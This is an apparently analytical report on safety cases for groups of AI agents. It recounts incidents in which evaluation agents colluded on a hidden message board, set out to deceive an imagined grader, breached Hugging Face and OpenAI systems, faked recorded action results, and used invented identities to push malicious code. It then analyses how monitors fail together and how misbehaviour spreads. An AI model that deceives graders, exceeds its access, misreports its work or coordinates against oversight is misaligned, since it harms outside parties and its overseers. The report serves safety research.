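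Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that could not be solved. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified flaw. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they set out to deceive the grader.

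This became a large joint project. One agent with a big remaining budget coordinated much of it and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left and talked them into experiments that risked ruining the recruits' own tasks but gave the rest useful information. The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find clues there about how the grader worked. When one agent showed that it could read files on the company's servers, hundreds of others dropped their work and joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part.

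OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so the grader the agents were trying to fool did not exist, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for the company's messaging system, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Some agents refused to take part. A few left the board after noting in their reasoning that the activity was unethical, and others vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset.

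OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The first message on a board dates from 12 May, during a training run. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents using the board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a service outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Their staff rebuilt the service, which unintentionally erased the messages, and agents had a new board by 8 July. A security alert exposed the activity on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

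That delay shows how an assumption in Clymer and colleagues' calculation for single subsystems can fail. The calculation assumes that the developer withdraws its systems after the first attempt it catches, but OpenAI staff saw early signs and the tests continued. A red team will therefore underestimate the risk if it counts every attempt someone notices as "caught" without checking that this person can get the agents stopped.

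The records are less reliable than a safety case would need. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the recorded result of at least one action, although the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. The investigators had six days and too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They did not notice the model lying but could not rule it out.

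### Agents that reused each other's accounts

AISI's security team discovered the third incident on 28 July 2026, when it noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

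In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

Cooperation between agents played a smaller part here than in the OpenAI incident. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

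Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This is a poor estimate of how often a new agent would do so, because some agents had help from earlier ones. The 43 runs therefore provide less information than 43 independent tests would. To measure how often agents fail without such help, evaluators have to remove everything one run leaves behind before they start the next.

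AISI had also made misbehaviour easier by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI does not yet know how far the agents understood that the people they contacted were real.

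### Four lessons from the incidents

William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), drew four lessons from these incidents in August 2026:

- Safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to the group.
- Misbehaviour that depends on an agent's situation can appear in many agents at once.
- Groups that escape control will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them.
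- Measures against collusion can make conflict or miscoordination worse, and the reverse.

The espionage campaign is the clearest case of safety failing to carry over, because each task looked harmless but together they made up an attack. The Hugging Face incident adds evidence about what groups can do, since Wijk and colleagues think that agents working alone could not have reached some of the group's milestones even with much more time. In Anthropic's experiment, groups and independent agents had found similar numbers of software flaws per token in the same code. Anderson argues that coordination helps more in real attacks, because many agents can act before the defenders respond and one agent can tell another what to look for.

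It is harder to tell whether being in the group also made agents behave worse. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% that joined the attack were therefore not typical agents. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board.

The lesson about ambition rests mostly on theory. Anderson expects agents with ambitious goals to seek help more often because they are more likely to get stuck alone. Anderson therefore predicts that the goals that create the greatest need for influence will spread furthest within a group, and that attempts to shut groups down will leave the most persistent groups. Anderson calls the evidence mixed because the OpenAI agents never pursued a goal beyond passing their test.

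Anderson also mentions that the agents re-established their board after OpenAI had cleared it. This only weakly supports the idea that persistent groups survive, because the agent that set up the main board in July belonged to a new batch and found the method on its own. Selection during training is a more plausible concern. OpenAI's monitors found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model.

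Different safety aims already conflict in how developers train their models. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and believes that the unauthorised cooperation resulted from this training. One agent had stopped because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, treating the message as if it were authorisation from its principal.

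Training agents to resist other agents also has drawbacks. Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business, and in a simulated market Claude then lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. OpenAI is now building exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Anderson worries that an agent trained to resist other agents may also persist more stubbornly with its task when a person tries to correct it.

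### Is the absence of stable goals enough?

Anderson's point about simultaneous misbehaviour leads to his strongest claim about safety cases, that one would fail if it relied on evidence that a developer's current models have no stable harmful goals. Many researchers worry about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues the same harmful goal in every situation and waits for a chance to act on it. A developer with evidence against such goals could argue that thousands of copies have nothing to conspire about, so any misbehaviour will be occasional and scattered.

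The reasoning is that copies of a model tend to react alike to the same situation, and many may share an environment, such as a company's code repository or a popular website. If something in that environment makes one copy misbehave, it can do the same to the others. One agent may also pass an idea to the next, as in the experiments with mind viruses. Either way, a large group could quickly turn harmful even though no agent had a harmful goal beforehand.

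If a developer runs 10,000 agents and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving in a given week, about one agent misbehaves each week and hardly ever more than five. If the risk is instead a 1 in 10,000 chance each week of an event that makes every agent misbehave, the average is still one agent per week, and tests of single agents would find the same rate. But all 10,000 agents would fail at once, and the developer would have no earlier case to learn from.

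In safety-case terms, Anderson has found an undercutting defeater. The premise about stable goals may be true, but the conclusion about scattered failures does not follow from it. Anderson's reasoning is sound, but it applies only to safety cases that depend on this premise. A developer who also has good evidence about monitoring or isolation could still reach the conclusion.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates the argument but does not prove it. It is an example only if the agents had no stable harmful goals before they found the board, and nobody has shown this. They may already have had a lasting tendency to cheat, or to help other agents regardless of the consequences. Knowing how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern could settle the matter, but the agreed scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation excluded both questions.

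Anderson cautions that OpenAI had disabled its monitoring systems for these tests and used models that were less inclined to refuse cyberattacks. Anderson also calls some of the conclusions "somewhat speculative" because it is unclear how much alignment training the models had received. Anderson adds that how strongly failures are correlated depends on their causes, which may differ between models, and considers correlated failures less dangerous than a group of coordinated schemers.

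OpenAI's later tests suggest that the missing safeguards mattered. When a model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

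Both results support an argument based on control, but each has a limitation. OpenAI had used its knowledge of what the agents did to improve its monitor, so testing the monitor on the same incident probably overstates how well it would work on a new one. A lower rate for each agent also does not translate directly into a lower risk for the group, because a single agent started the main message board and other agents then needed only to find it. Anderson recommends that developers use a different model as the monitor, ideally from another family.

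### Anthropic's risk reports and system cards

Anthropic's published arguments include the kind of premise that Anderson attacks, but they don't rely on it alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a section on the claim that its models have no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and only limited "context-dependent misalignment". The latter is misbehaviour that a particular situation brings out, which is Anderson's concern. A later risk update for Anthropic's model Mythos Preview discusses, under monitoring and security, what constrains the spread of such misbehaviour and of complex plans. Anthropic therefore treats spread as something that safeguards can limit, as well as a property of the model.

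The next full report appeared in August 2026. A commentary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, lists the report's three threat models as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Interactions between agents are not a separate threat model, so they count only as far as they contribute to one of these. Anderson thinks that the report takes context-dependent misalignment seriously and that its view of present risk is broadly reasonable, but believes Anthropic underestimates the chance that failures spread very widely in the places where they could do the most damage. Anderson also expects many of Anthropic's arguments to weaken as models improve and developers train more agents in groups.

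In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Its explanation mentions no funded experiment or proof about groups of agents. Anthropic does not quantify the change, and an evaluator cannot tell from it how much of the risk comes from interactions between agents.

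System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, contain few tests of groups of agents. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on "multi-agent orchestration", alongside skills such as searching for information and using a computer. Anderson describes the multi-agent tests as basic measures of ability. The only other multi-agent test Anderson found in any system card was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

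A test of orchestration measures how well a model can use a team of agents to complete a task. Poor performance on dangerous tasks could support an inability argument, but if the team did well, the developer would need evidence about how it tends to behave. Vending-Bench Arena gives some evidence of this kind, but only for agents competing in a simulated market.

### OpenAI's move toward safety cases

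OpenAI began to describe its safety work in terms of safety cases after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of incidents.

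This extends the safety case from deployment back to training, much as Feakins and colleagues had recommended. The incidents are a good reason to do this. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and the main model was never intended for release, so a safety case limited to a deployed product would not have covered the attack.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The findings included communication between isolated tasks, escapes from virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Such tests could support the premise that agents on separate tasks cannot exchange messages. They reveal much less about agents that the developer allows to communicate, which OpenAI also trains and deploys in teams.

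OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It adds safety cases to the company's process and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Frontier training now takes place offline. The system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and a central control can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

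A quick halt helps only after a person or program has recognised the problem. In the summer, the warning signs lasted for weeks before OpenAI understood them. The automatic stop for internet access addresses part of this, as do two changes that OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff should also pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

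The rule is stricter for Astra-class models and covers all tool use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

OpenAI's evidence about interactions thus comes mainly from its own incident, its attacks on its own containment and the outside investigation. Its account of the incident mentions none of the funded research on groups of agents. CAIF's 2025 catalogue, which is part of that research, had already described the danger as "emergent agency".

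### Google DeepMind and the focus on single models

Google DeepMind helps fund the 2026 joint call. But if Anderson's count is complete, the company had reported no multi-agent tests in a system card by August 2026, with the possible exception of Vending-Bench Arena.

Developers' safety policies encourage this focus on single models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that these policies share an intention to run evaluations that do not underestimate "the full capabilities of the model". A developer could meet this standard for every model it builds and still underestimate what several hundred copies can do together. To avoid this, a policy would have to specify the largest group the developer intends to run and require tests at that size, with the tools and means of communication the agents will have.

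## Which premises a deployment safety case could take from this work

A developer that deploys agents in groups has to make claims about those groups, which research could in principle support. Five such claims would be especially useful as premises. To support one, a result has to concern the deployed system or its setting, come from conditions that match the deployment, give a rate or bound, and hold for the whole deployment period. No result so far meets all four requirements for any of the five claims, though narrower versions of some are close to being supported.

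The table places each claim within the steps of the framework by Clymer and colleagues.

| Candidate premise | Place in the safety case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The group lacks a dangerous capability | Interactions between subsystems | Not supported |
| A property shown for one agent holds for the group | Link between single subsystems and their interactions | False in general; true in a special case that nobody has confirmed for real agents |
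| Separate safety checks fail independently | Control of single subsystems, and interactions between them | Contradicted by the best evidence; developers can measure joint failures instead |
| Bad behaviour does not spread | Interactions between subsystems | Within reach for self-spreading ideas; false for cheating |
| Outside agents can be identified and held to commitments | Assumptions about the deployment setting | Not supported across company boundaries |

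No published study can meet the requirement about time, because a study describes particular models on the day they were tested. Only the developer can, by promising to repeat the test after each change. The verdicts therefore depend mainly on the other three requirements.

### The group lacks a dangerous capability

A precise premise might be that no group of up to 500 of the company's agents, with their current models, tools and message channels, can break into a well-defended network more than once in 1,000 attempts. The developer would then not need to show whether the agents would try.

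Clymer and colleagues describe how to argue that a single model is unable to cause a catastrophe. A red team lists the ways the model could cause one and designs simpler "proxy tasks" that any model capable of those attacks could complete. The developer then trains the model on the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails. With a group, the developer would also have to train the agents to work together and look for the best way to divide the work, since a group may fail only because it is badly organised. The agents might also hide their abilities as the group grows. Clymer and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of individual outputs, which would expose only the more blatant cases.

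The most favourable evidence is Anthropic's in-house comparison, in which cooperating and independent agents did about equally well per token within the same code. The comparison covers only one skill and one group size. The investigators' findings about the Hugging Face incident also undercut any safety case that infers a group's limits from tests of single agents.

Existing benchmarks don't fill the gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* identifies nine that focus mainly on multi-agent safety. All nine run in sandboxes and give the agents a restricted set of tools, so an agent that does no harm may lack the means to do it. None tests how agents coordinate over long periods in a production system. Several measure how much damage a group can do, which is useful for a different purpose. For example, Ren and colleagues found that collusion roughly doubled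 the rate of successful fraud by agents on social platforms.

The claim therefore fails on matching conditions and on the bound. *Colosseum*, one of the nine benchmarks and partly funded by Schmidt Sciences, measures whether agents collude, not how much they could achieve.

### A property shown for one agent holds for the group

This would be the most valuable of the five premises because it would let developers test agents one at a time. A company that had shown that each of its agents, working alone, lets a person switch it off could then conclude that any group of up to 20 such agents does the same.

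The proofs by Agrawal and colleagues and by Spera rebut the general claim. But Agrawal and colleagues, with support from MATS and the Pivotal Research Fellowship, also proved that corrigible agents stay corrigible in a group if their payoffs simply add up. Of the funded results, this one most resembles a premise for a safety case.

A developer could try to design for this condition. Agents that each translate a separate document probably come close to it, while agents that share an advertising budget do not. The developer still could not apply the theorem to a deployed system until somebody showed that language-model agents weigh their options as the proof assumes.

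Even the property of the single agent can be hard to define. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compares twelve models on four safety benchmarks. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that they are identical, so the comparison gives no evidence that the benchmarks agree. Some disagreement is natural, because the benchmarks cover different dangers, such as harmful requests from users and malicious instructions hidden in web pages. But a developer can't treat "safety" as a single property that carries over from one agent to a group. The safety case has to name the property, as Tilli's work on agent properties also requires.

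Groups of agents can leak private data without the leak appearing in their final outputs. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested groups of agents on 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business. Much of the leaked data passed through messages between agents, and an audit of final outputs alone missed 41.7% of the violations. This result is an undercutting defeater for a developer's claim that a group protects private data because its answers to users show no leaks.

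### Separate safety checks fail independently

Developers often use several checks, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The premise would be that two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions, and that a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. This premise could support a control argument about a single agent and its monitors, and it resembles the claim about shared weaknesses in Clymer and colleagues' answer to infectious jailbreaks.

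If the two miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)].

The first term is the probability that both checks miss if they are independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. With both miss rates at 1% and a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss is 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.00505, or about 0.5%.

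| Correlation between misses | Dangerous actions that both miss | Number per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 505 |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.5 makes joint misses about 50 times as common as the independent calculation predicts. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes them twice as common as predicted. A developer therefore can't defend the calculation by saying the checks are mostly independent.

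*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides the best evidence on how strongly agents' failures are correlated. The three are independent researchers with no known grant. They gave pairs of agents 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a customer against a watchlist. One agent handed its work to the other, and ordinary software marked the results, so no AI judge could distort the comparison. The first agent always ran on the same Mistral model. The second ran on that model, a smaller Mistral model or a Google model, with 6,000 tasks for each pairing.

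When both agents used the same model, the first failed 39.4% of the tasks and the second failed 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed 36.3%. Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, both failed 90%. With the Google model as the second agent, that figure was 79%. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the association between the agents' failures, but choosing one from a different company made no consistent further difference.

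Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern when agents worked on a task without seeing each other's output, so bad handoffs probably don't explain all of it. They could explain some of it when the second agent has to work with what the first produces. Bhardwaj and colleagues also point out that the replacement models differed in both ability and origin, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

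A correlation depends partly on how often each agent fails, so the results can't be applied directly to monitors that miss only 1% of attacks. The odds ratio, which compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails with its odds when the first succeeds, is less sensitive to failure rates. It was about 784 for two copies of the same model and 107 for the Mistral and Google pair. If two monitors with 1% miss rates had an odds ratio of 784, both would miss about 0.7% of attacks. With a ratio of 107, both would miss about 0.4%. Real monitors may behave differently, but both figures are at least 40 times the 0.01% expected if the monitors failed independently.

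This is a defeater for any safety case that multiplies miss rates without measuring the correlation. The developer would do better to give the second monitor no credit, because two checks can never jointly miss more than the better one misses alone. Another better option is to measure joint misses directly. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.02%, the developer would need about 15,000 test attacks with no joint misses. Even independent monitors would produce one or two joint misses in that many attacks, so a realistic test would have to be larger.

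### A bound that does not assume independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose a way to guarantee a system's reliability without assuming that its agents fail independently. Each agent has a "behavioural contract", a list of rules such as a spending limit, and the method gives a lower bound on how often every agent keeps its contract.

The bound is often useless when only the agents' individual success rates are known. For n agents, the guaranteed minimum is the sum of their success rates minus (n − 1). For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, that is 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0.

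Data on how often agents succeed together gives a better bound. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60 of 100 tasks, and every pair succeeds together on about 46.5. Agent 1's 60 successes include the 46.5 it shares with agent 2 and the 46.5 it shares with agent 3, so these two sets must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 tasks. All three agents succeed on those tasks, so the system's reliability is at least 33%, however the failures are related.

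For larger systems, a computer does the equivalent calculation in four steps:

1. List every pattern of success and failure. Four agents have 16.
2. Measure how often each agent, each pair and, if possible, each group of three succeeds, and put a margin of error around every measurement.
3. Consider every way of assigning probabilities to the patterns that fits the measurements within those margins.
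4. Report the lowest probability of complete success among them.

If the measurements are within their margins, the true probabilities are among the candidates, so the reported figure can't be too high. Bhardwaj and colleagues set the margins so that this holds with 95% confidence.

They tried the method on four agents that ran on the same model and attempted 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. With data on single agents and pairs, the guaranteed minimum for that share was 24.6%, and data on groups of three raised it to 41.2%.

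A more familiar approach is to fit a statistical model of how the failures are related. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a case in which such a model matches all the data on single agents and pairs but is wrong about all three agents together. The model's lower bound was supposed to be correct 95% of the time, but it was correct in only 36% of trials with 250 tasks. With 2,000 tasks, this fell to 1%, because the extra data narrowed the model's uncertainty around the wrong number. The researchers' own bound was correct in every trial.

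The method has important limits:

- It bounds the chance that every agent succeeds, not the chance that every safety check misses the same attack, so it does not repair the calculation for two monitors. In a chain where every agent must succeed, positively correlated failures actually help. Multiplication predicted that the two same-model agents would both succeed on 38% of tasks, and they did so on 60%.
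- The test tasks must be a random sample of the kind the system will face. An attacker who searches for the system's weak points breaks this assumption.
- A guarantee covers particular model versions in a particular arrangement, and an upgrade cancels it.
- The number of patterns doubles with each added agent. Fifty agents would have more than a quadrillion.
- The main tests used mid-sized open models and only two to four agents.

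A developer could probably adapt the same calculation to find the highest possible rate at which several checks all miss, though Bhardwaj and colleagues do not do this. This could be useful for five or six monitors that the developer had tested only in pairs and threes, but for two monitors it would add nothing to counting joint misses.

The numbers are also far from what a safety case needs. A guaranteed success rate of 41% may be informative for a refund system, but Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe.

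Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a second kind of certificate for developers who watch a system continuously. Suppose a developer wants to reject the claim that the system succeeds at most 80% of the time. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check the result as often as it likes and reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20, which would happen if the first 26 trials all succeeded.

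This seems to help with the requirement that a premise hold for the whole deployment period, but the certificate concerns past performance. It remains valid once the stake has reached 20, even through 340 consecutive failures in one test. A developer would need a separate alarm to detect when a system gets worse.

### Bad behaviour does not spread

A developer could claim that if one agent in a team of 20 starts to misbehave, in 99% of cases no more than two others will copy it before a monitor isolates them. This claim belongs in the part of the safety case that predicts group behavior, and it assumes that the monitor acts in time. Clymer and colleagues warn that infectious jailbreaks are most dangerous when they have a long "incubation period", during which the affected agents seem normal. A quarantine would then come too late, so the developer also needs evidence about how quickly the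 monitor detects affected agents.

The evidence differs greatly depending on what is spreading between agents. For ideas that tell agents to pass them on, the "mind virus" experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues are encouraging, because a short warning worked well and a company could easily repeat the tests in its own system. A safety case could therefore realistically include a narrow premise about such ideas, but supporting it would take many runs, since twenty runs without an outbreak would still be compatible with a true outbreak rate of 14%.

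Vaid's experiments rebut the claim for cheating, since most agents copied an accepted cheat even though their instructions forbade it. Neither study came from the funding this report covers. Anthropic and EPFL supported the first, and Vaid's employer supported the second.

Warning agents to expect an adversary also did little to protect them from a hostile member of the group. In one of the nine multi-agent benchmarks, Nöther and colleagues had one compromised agent try to manipulate the others into harmful actions. It succeeded in 3% to 53% of attempts, depending on the model and how the agents were arranged. Larger models were often more vulnerable than smaller ones.

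Ordinary mistakes can spread too. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event when one of them, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent looked for the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them the list did not exist. Each agent lost more than eight hours before a person ended the search.

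This case is a problem for a developer who hopes to stop errors by mixing models, because the group already contained different models. Reid and colleagues consider variety a real but limited barrier. They suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have distinguished the empty file from a real list.

A safety case therefore has to specify what it claims will not spread. The premise "self-promoting ideas do not spread among our coding agents" could be supported fairly soon, but "bad behaviour does not spread" could not.

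### Outside agents can be identified and held to commitments

This premise matters when a company's agents deal with agents owned by others. In the bargaining example, the retailer would like to claim that every sales agent it meets has a known company behind it and that a reliable system enforces their deals.

The step on deployment assumptions can include a claim about a register of agents or a payment system that enforces contracts, because these should work the same way whatever model the supplier uses. The step excludes claims about how AI systems behave, such as a claim that the supplier's agent will bargain honestly.

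Inside one company, identification depends mostly on good administration. According to Reid and colleagues, it fails when several people share the account an agent uses, when an agent serves several people without recording which one it is working for, or when the identity system does not link the agent to a responsible owner. Mature standards exist for fixing all three problems, so a developer could support this part of the premise with an ordinary security audit, without waiting for new research.

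A safety case has much weaker support for interactions between companies. Agents' identities are often temporary, and dismissal or liability does not deter an agent as it might an employee. A company may not know that it is dealing with outside agents. Reid and colleagues warn that a customer may use a personal agent, such as one built on OpenClaw, to talk to a company's chatbot. Two agents then interact in a system the company designed for a person and a machine. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* lists agent IDs and tools for tracking agents among the features that still need research before anyone can govern such systems.

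The best funded evidence on commitments is CoopEval, which acknowledges the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and the AI Safety Fund. Its results with contracts show why enforcement would be valuable, but they depend on the assumption that enforcement works. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme has not yet delivered the missing enforcement tools.

Enforcement also depends on finding out who broke the agreement. Reid and colleagues give three reasons this can fail in a group. The records may be incomplete, they may be complete but too complicated to show which step was decisive, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. In the last case, a contract that penalises the agent at fault can't be enforced, because no single agent is at fault.

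None of this work measures how often identification or enforcement fails between companies, so a safety case that uses this premise has no failure rate to cite. The experiments also do not match the conditions of a real market.

### Should funders start from the premises?

These verdicts suggest that funders could spend research money better by starting with a premise developers need and paying for evidence about it. For example, a funder could ask researchers to measure how often pairs of widely used monitors miss the same attacks. Applicants would know what to measure, developers could use the numbers, and a discouraging result would be as useful as an encouraging one.

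The UK AI Security Institute already comes close to this by asking what "independent" models have to mean. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that empirical work on a premise can be simple. They fixed their main hypotheses in advance, changed one model at a time and reported that one of their predictions failed.

The approach has drawbacks. A funder has to guess which premises will matter in two or three years, and measured rates go out of date when developers replace their models. Researchers funded to support a premise may also be reluctant to find that it is false. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Auditors would keep checking after deployment and withdraw approval if new evidence invalidated the argument. This would reduce researchers' reluctance by giving research that produces defeaters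 an obvious use.

Others could object that a safety case is the wrong standard for this research. One reason is that a single developer usually writes a safety case, but some failures can't be attributed to any one party. If the agents of 50 companies together cause a price collapse, each company may have had a sound argument for its own agent. Reid and colleagues start from this problem and say that interactions can produce failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach".

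The objection holds for the open internet, but not for every case with many parties. Reid and colleagues describe a middle tier in which several organisations accept common rules, for example in a shared marketplace. The marketplace's operator could require identification, limit how fast agents trade and exclude those that break the rules. It could also write a safety case for the whole marketplace, even though it built none of the agents. The four requirements would still be reasonable, because a claim that a market is safe needs relevant evidence and a measured rate as much as a claim about one company's product does.

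The other reason is that early research is useful indirectly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) describes its catalogue of multi-agent risks as a foundation for further research and a basis for policymakers. It would be unfair to judge such a work by whether a developer can quote a failure rate from it.

There is some evidence of an indirect effect. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda cites a specific page of the catalogue by Hammond and colleagues in its question about independence. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite the catalogue among earlier works that identified correlated failure as a concern. These citations show how a general description can lead to a more exact question and then to an experiment, though they don't prove that the Institute or Bhardwaj and colleagues would have overlooked the problem without the catalogue.

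The argument from indirect benefits is strongest for basic theory and early surveys of a field, and weaker for benchmarks and simulations, whose purpose is to measure something. It is also hard to disprove, because a funder can always say that the benefit has yet to arrive. As a reasonable compromise, funders could ask applicants in basic research which later question their result might help answer, and applicants with a testbed which premise it could support or defeat.

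### Plans for agents that belong to many parties

Three documents from 2026 approach the problem without relying on one developer's argument. On 2 September, CAIF published a governance memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) lists its five areas for action:

- Identify: give agents standard IDs and keep registers of models.
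- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude or come into conflict.
- Monitor: watch deployed agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which AI systems act.
- Report: share information about incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

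The first three areas would help produce evidence for the premises about outside agents, group behaviour and spread. Reporting would reveal defeaters sooner. The last area covers why a company would gather the evidence at all, which a safety case leaves out. However, liability depends on tracing harm to somebody, which is difficult when no single action was decisive.

The memo's areas for action also need someone to carry them out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's page for a 10 September seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), lists as topics which actors are best placed to take each action and how to coordinate their responsibilities. An insurer or regulator acting on the memo would also need the kind of measured failure rates that safety cases lack.

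The August framework by Reid and colleagues is more specific about responsibility. It divides deployments into three tiers, according to whether one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. For each risk, it identifies who can act. A company that processes insurance claims with its own agents can change any of them. In a marketplace, the company depends partly on the operator, and on the open internet it depends on public infrastructure and voluntary standards.

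The framework gives a company a practical way to decide whether to deploy at all, and shows policymakers which risks nobody can currently control. It is less useful for deciding whether the remaining risk is small enough. A company that adopted every measure it recommends, such as structured forms, varied models and checks on where information came from, would still not know how often its agents would fail. The framework covers a selection of risks and controls, chosen partly by the strength of the evidence, and Reid and colleagues do not offer it as proof of safety.

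The 2026 Singapore Consensus has the widest support of the three. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of frontier AI companies and government safety institutes. The Consensus sets research priorities, such as adversarial tests of several agents working together and infrastructure for tracing what agents do. A companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents, one of which is multi-agent stability. According to the report, the practices behind these principles vary in maturity, and those for multi-agent systems are still being researched.

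Agreement on priorities can help funders avoid duplicating work and gives some assurance that a research question matters to more than one company or country, but it can't replace research results. A developer could cite the Consensus in a safety case to show that experts consider correlated failure important. The citation wouldn't show that the developer's own monitors avoid such failure.

The Consensus also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them, which complicates the case for more research of any kind. The Hugging Face attack is partly an example, because better evidence about groups of agents would not have helped OpenAI unless somebody had acted on the early warnings. Insurance, liability and incident reporting address that problem more directly than a new premise would.
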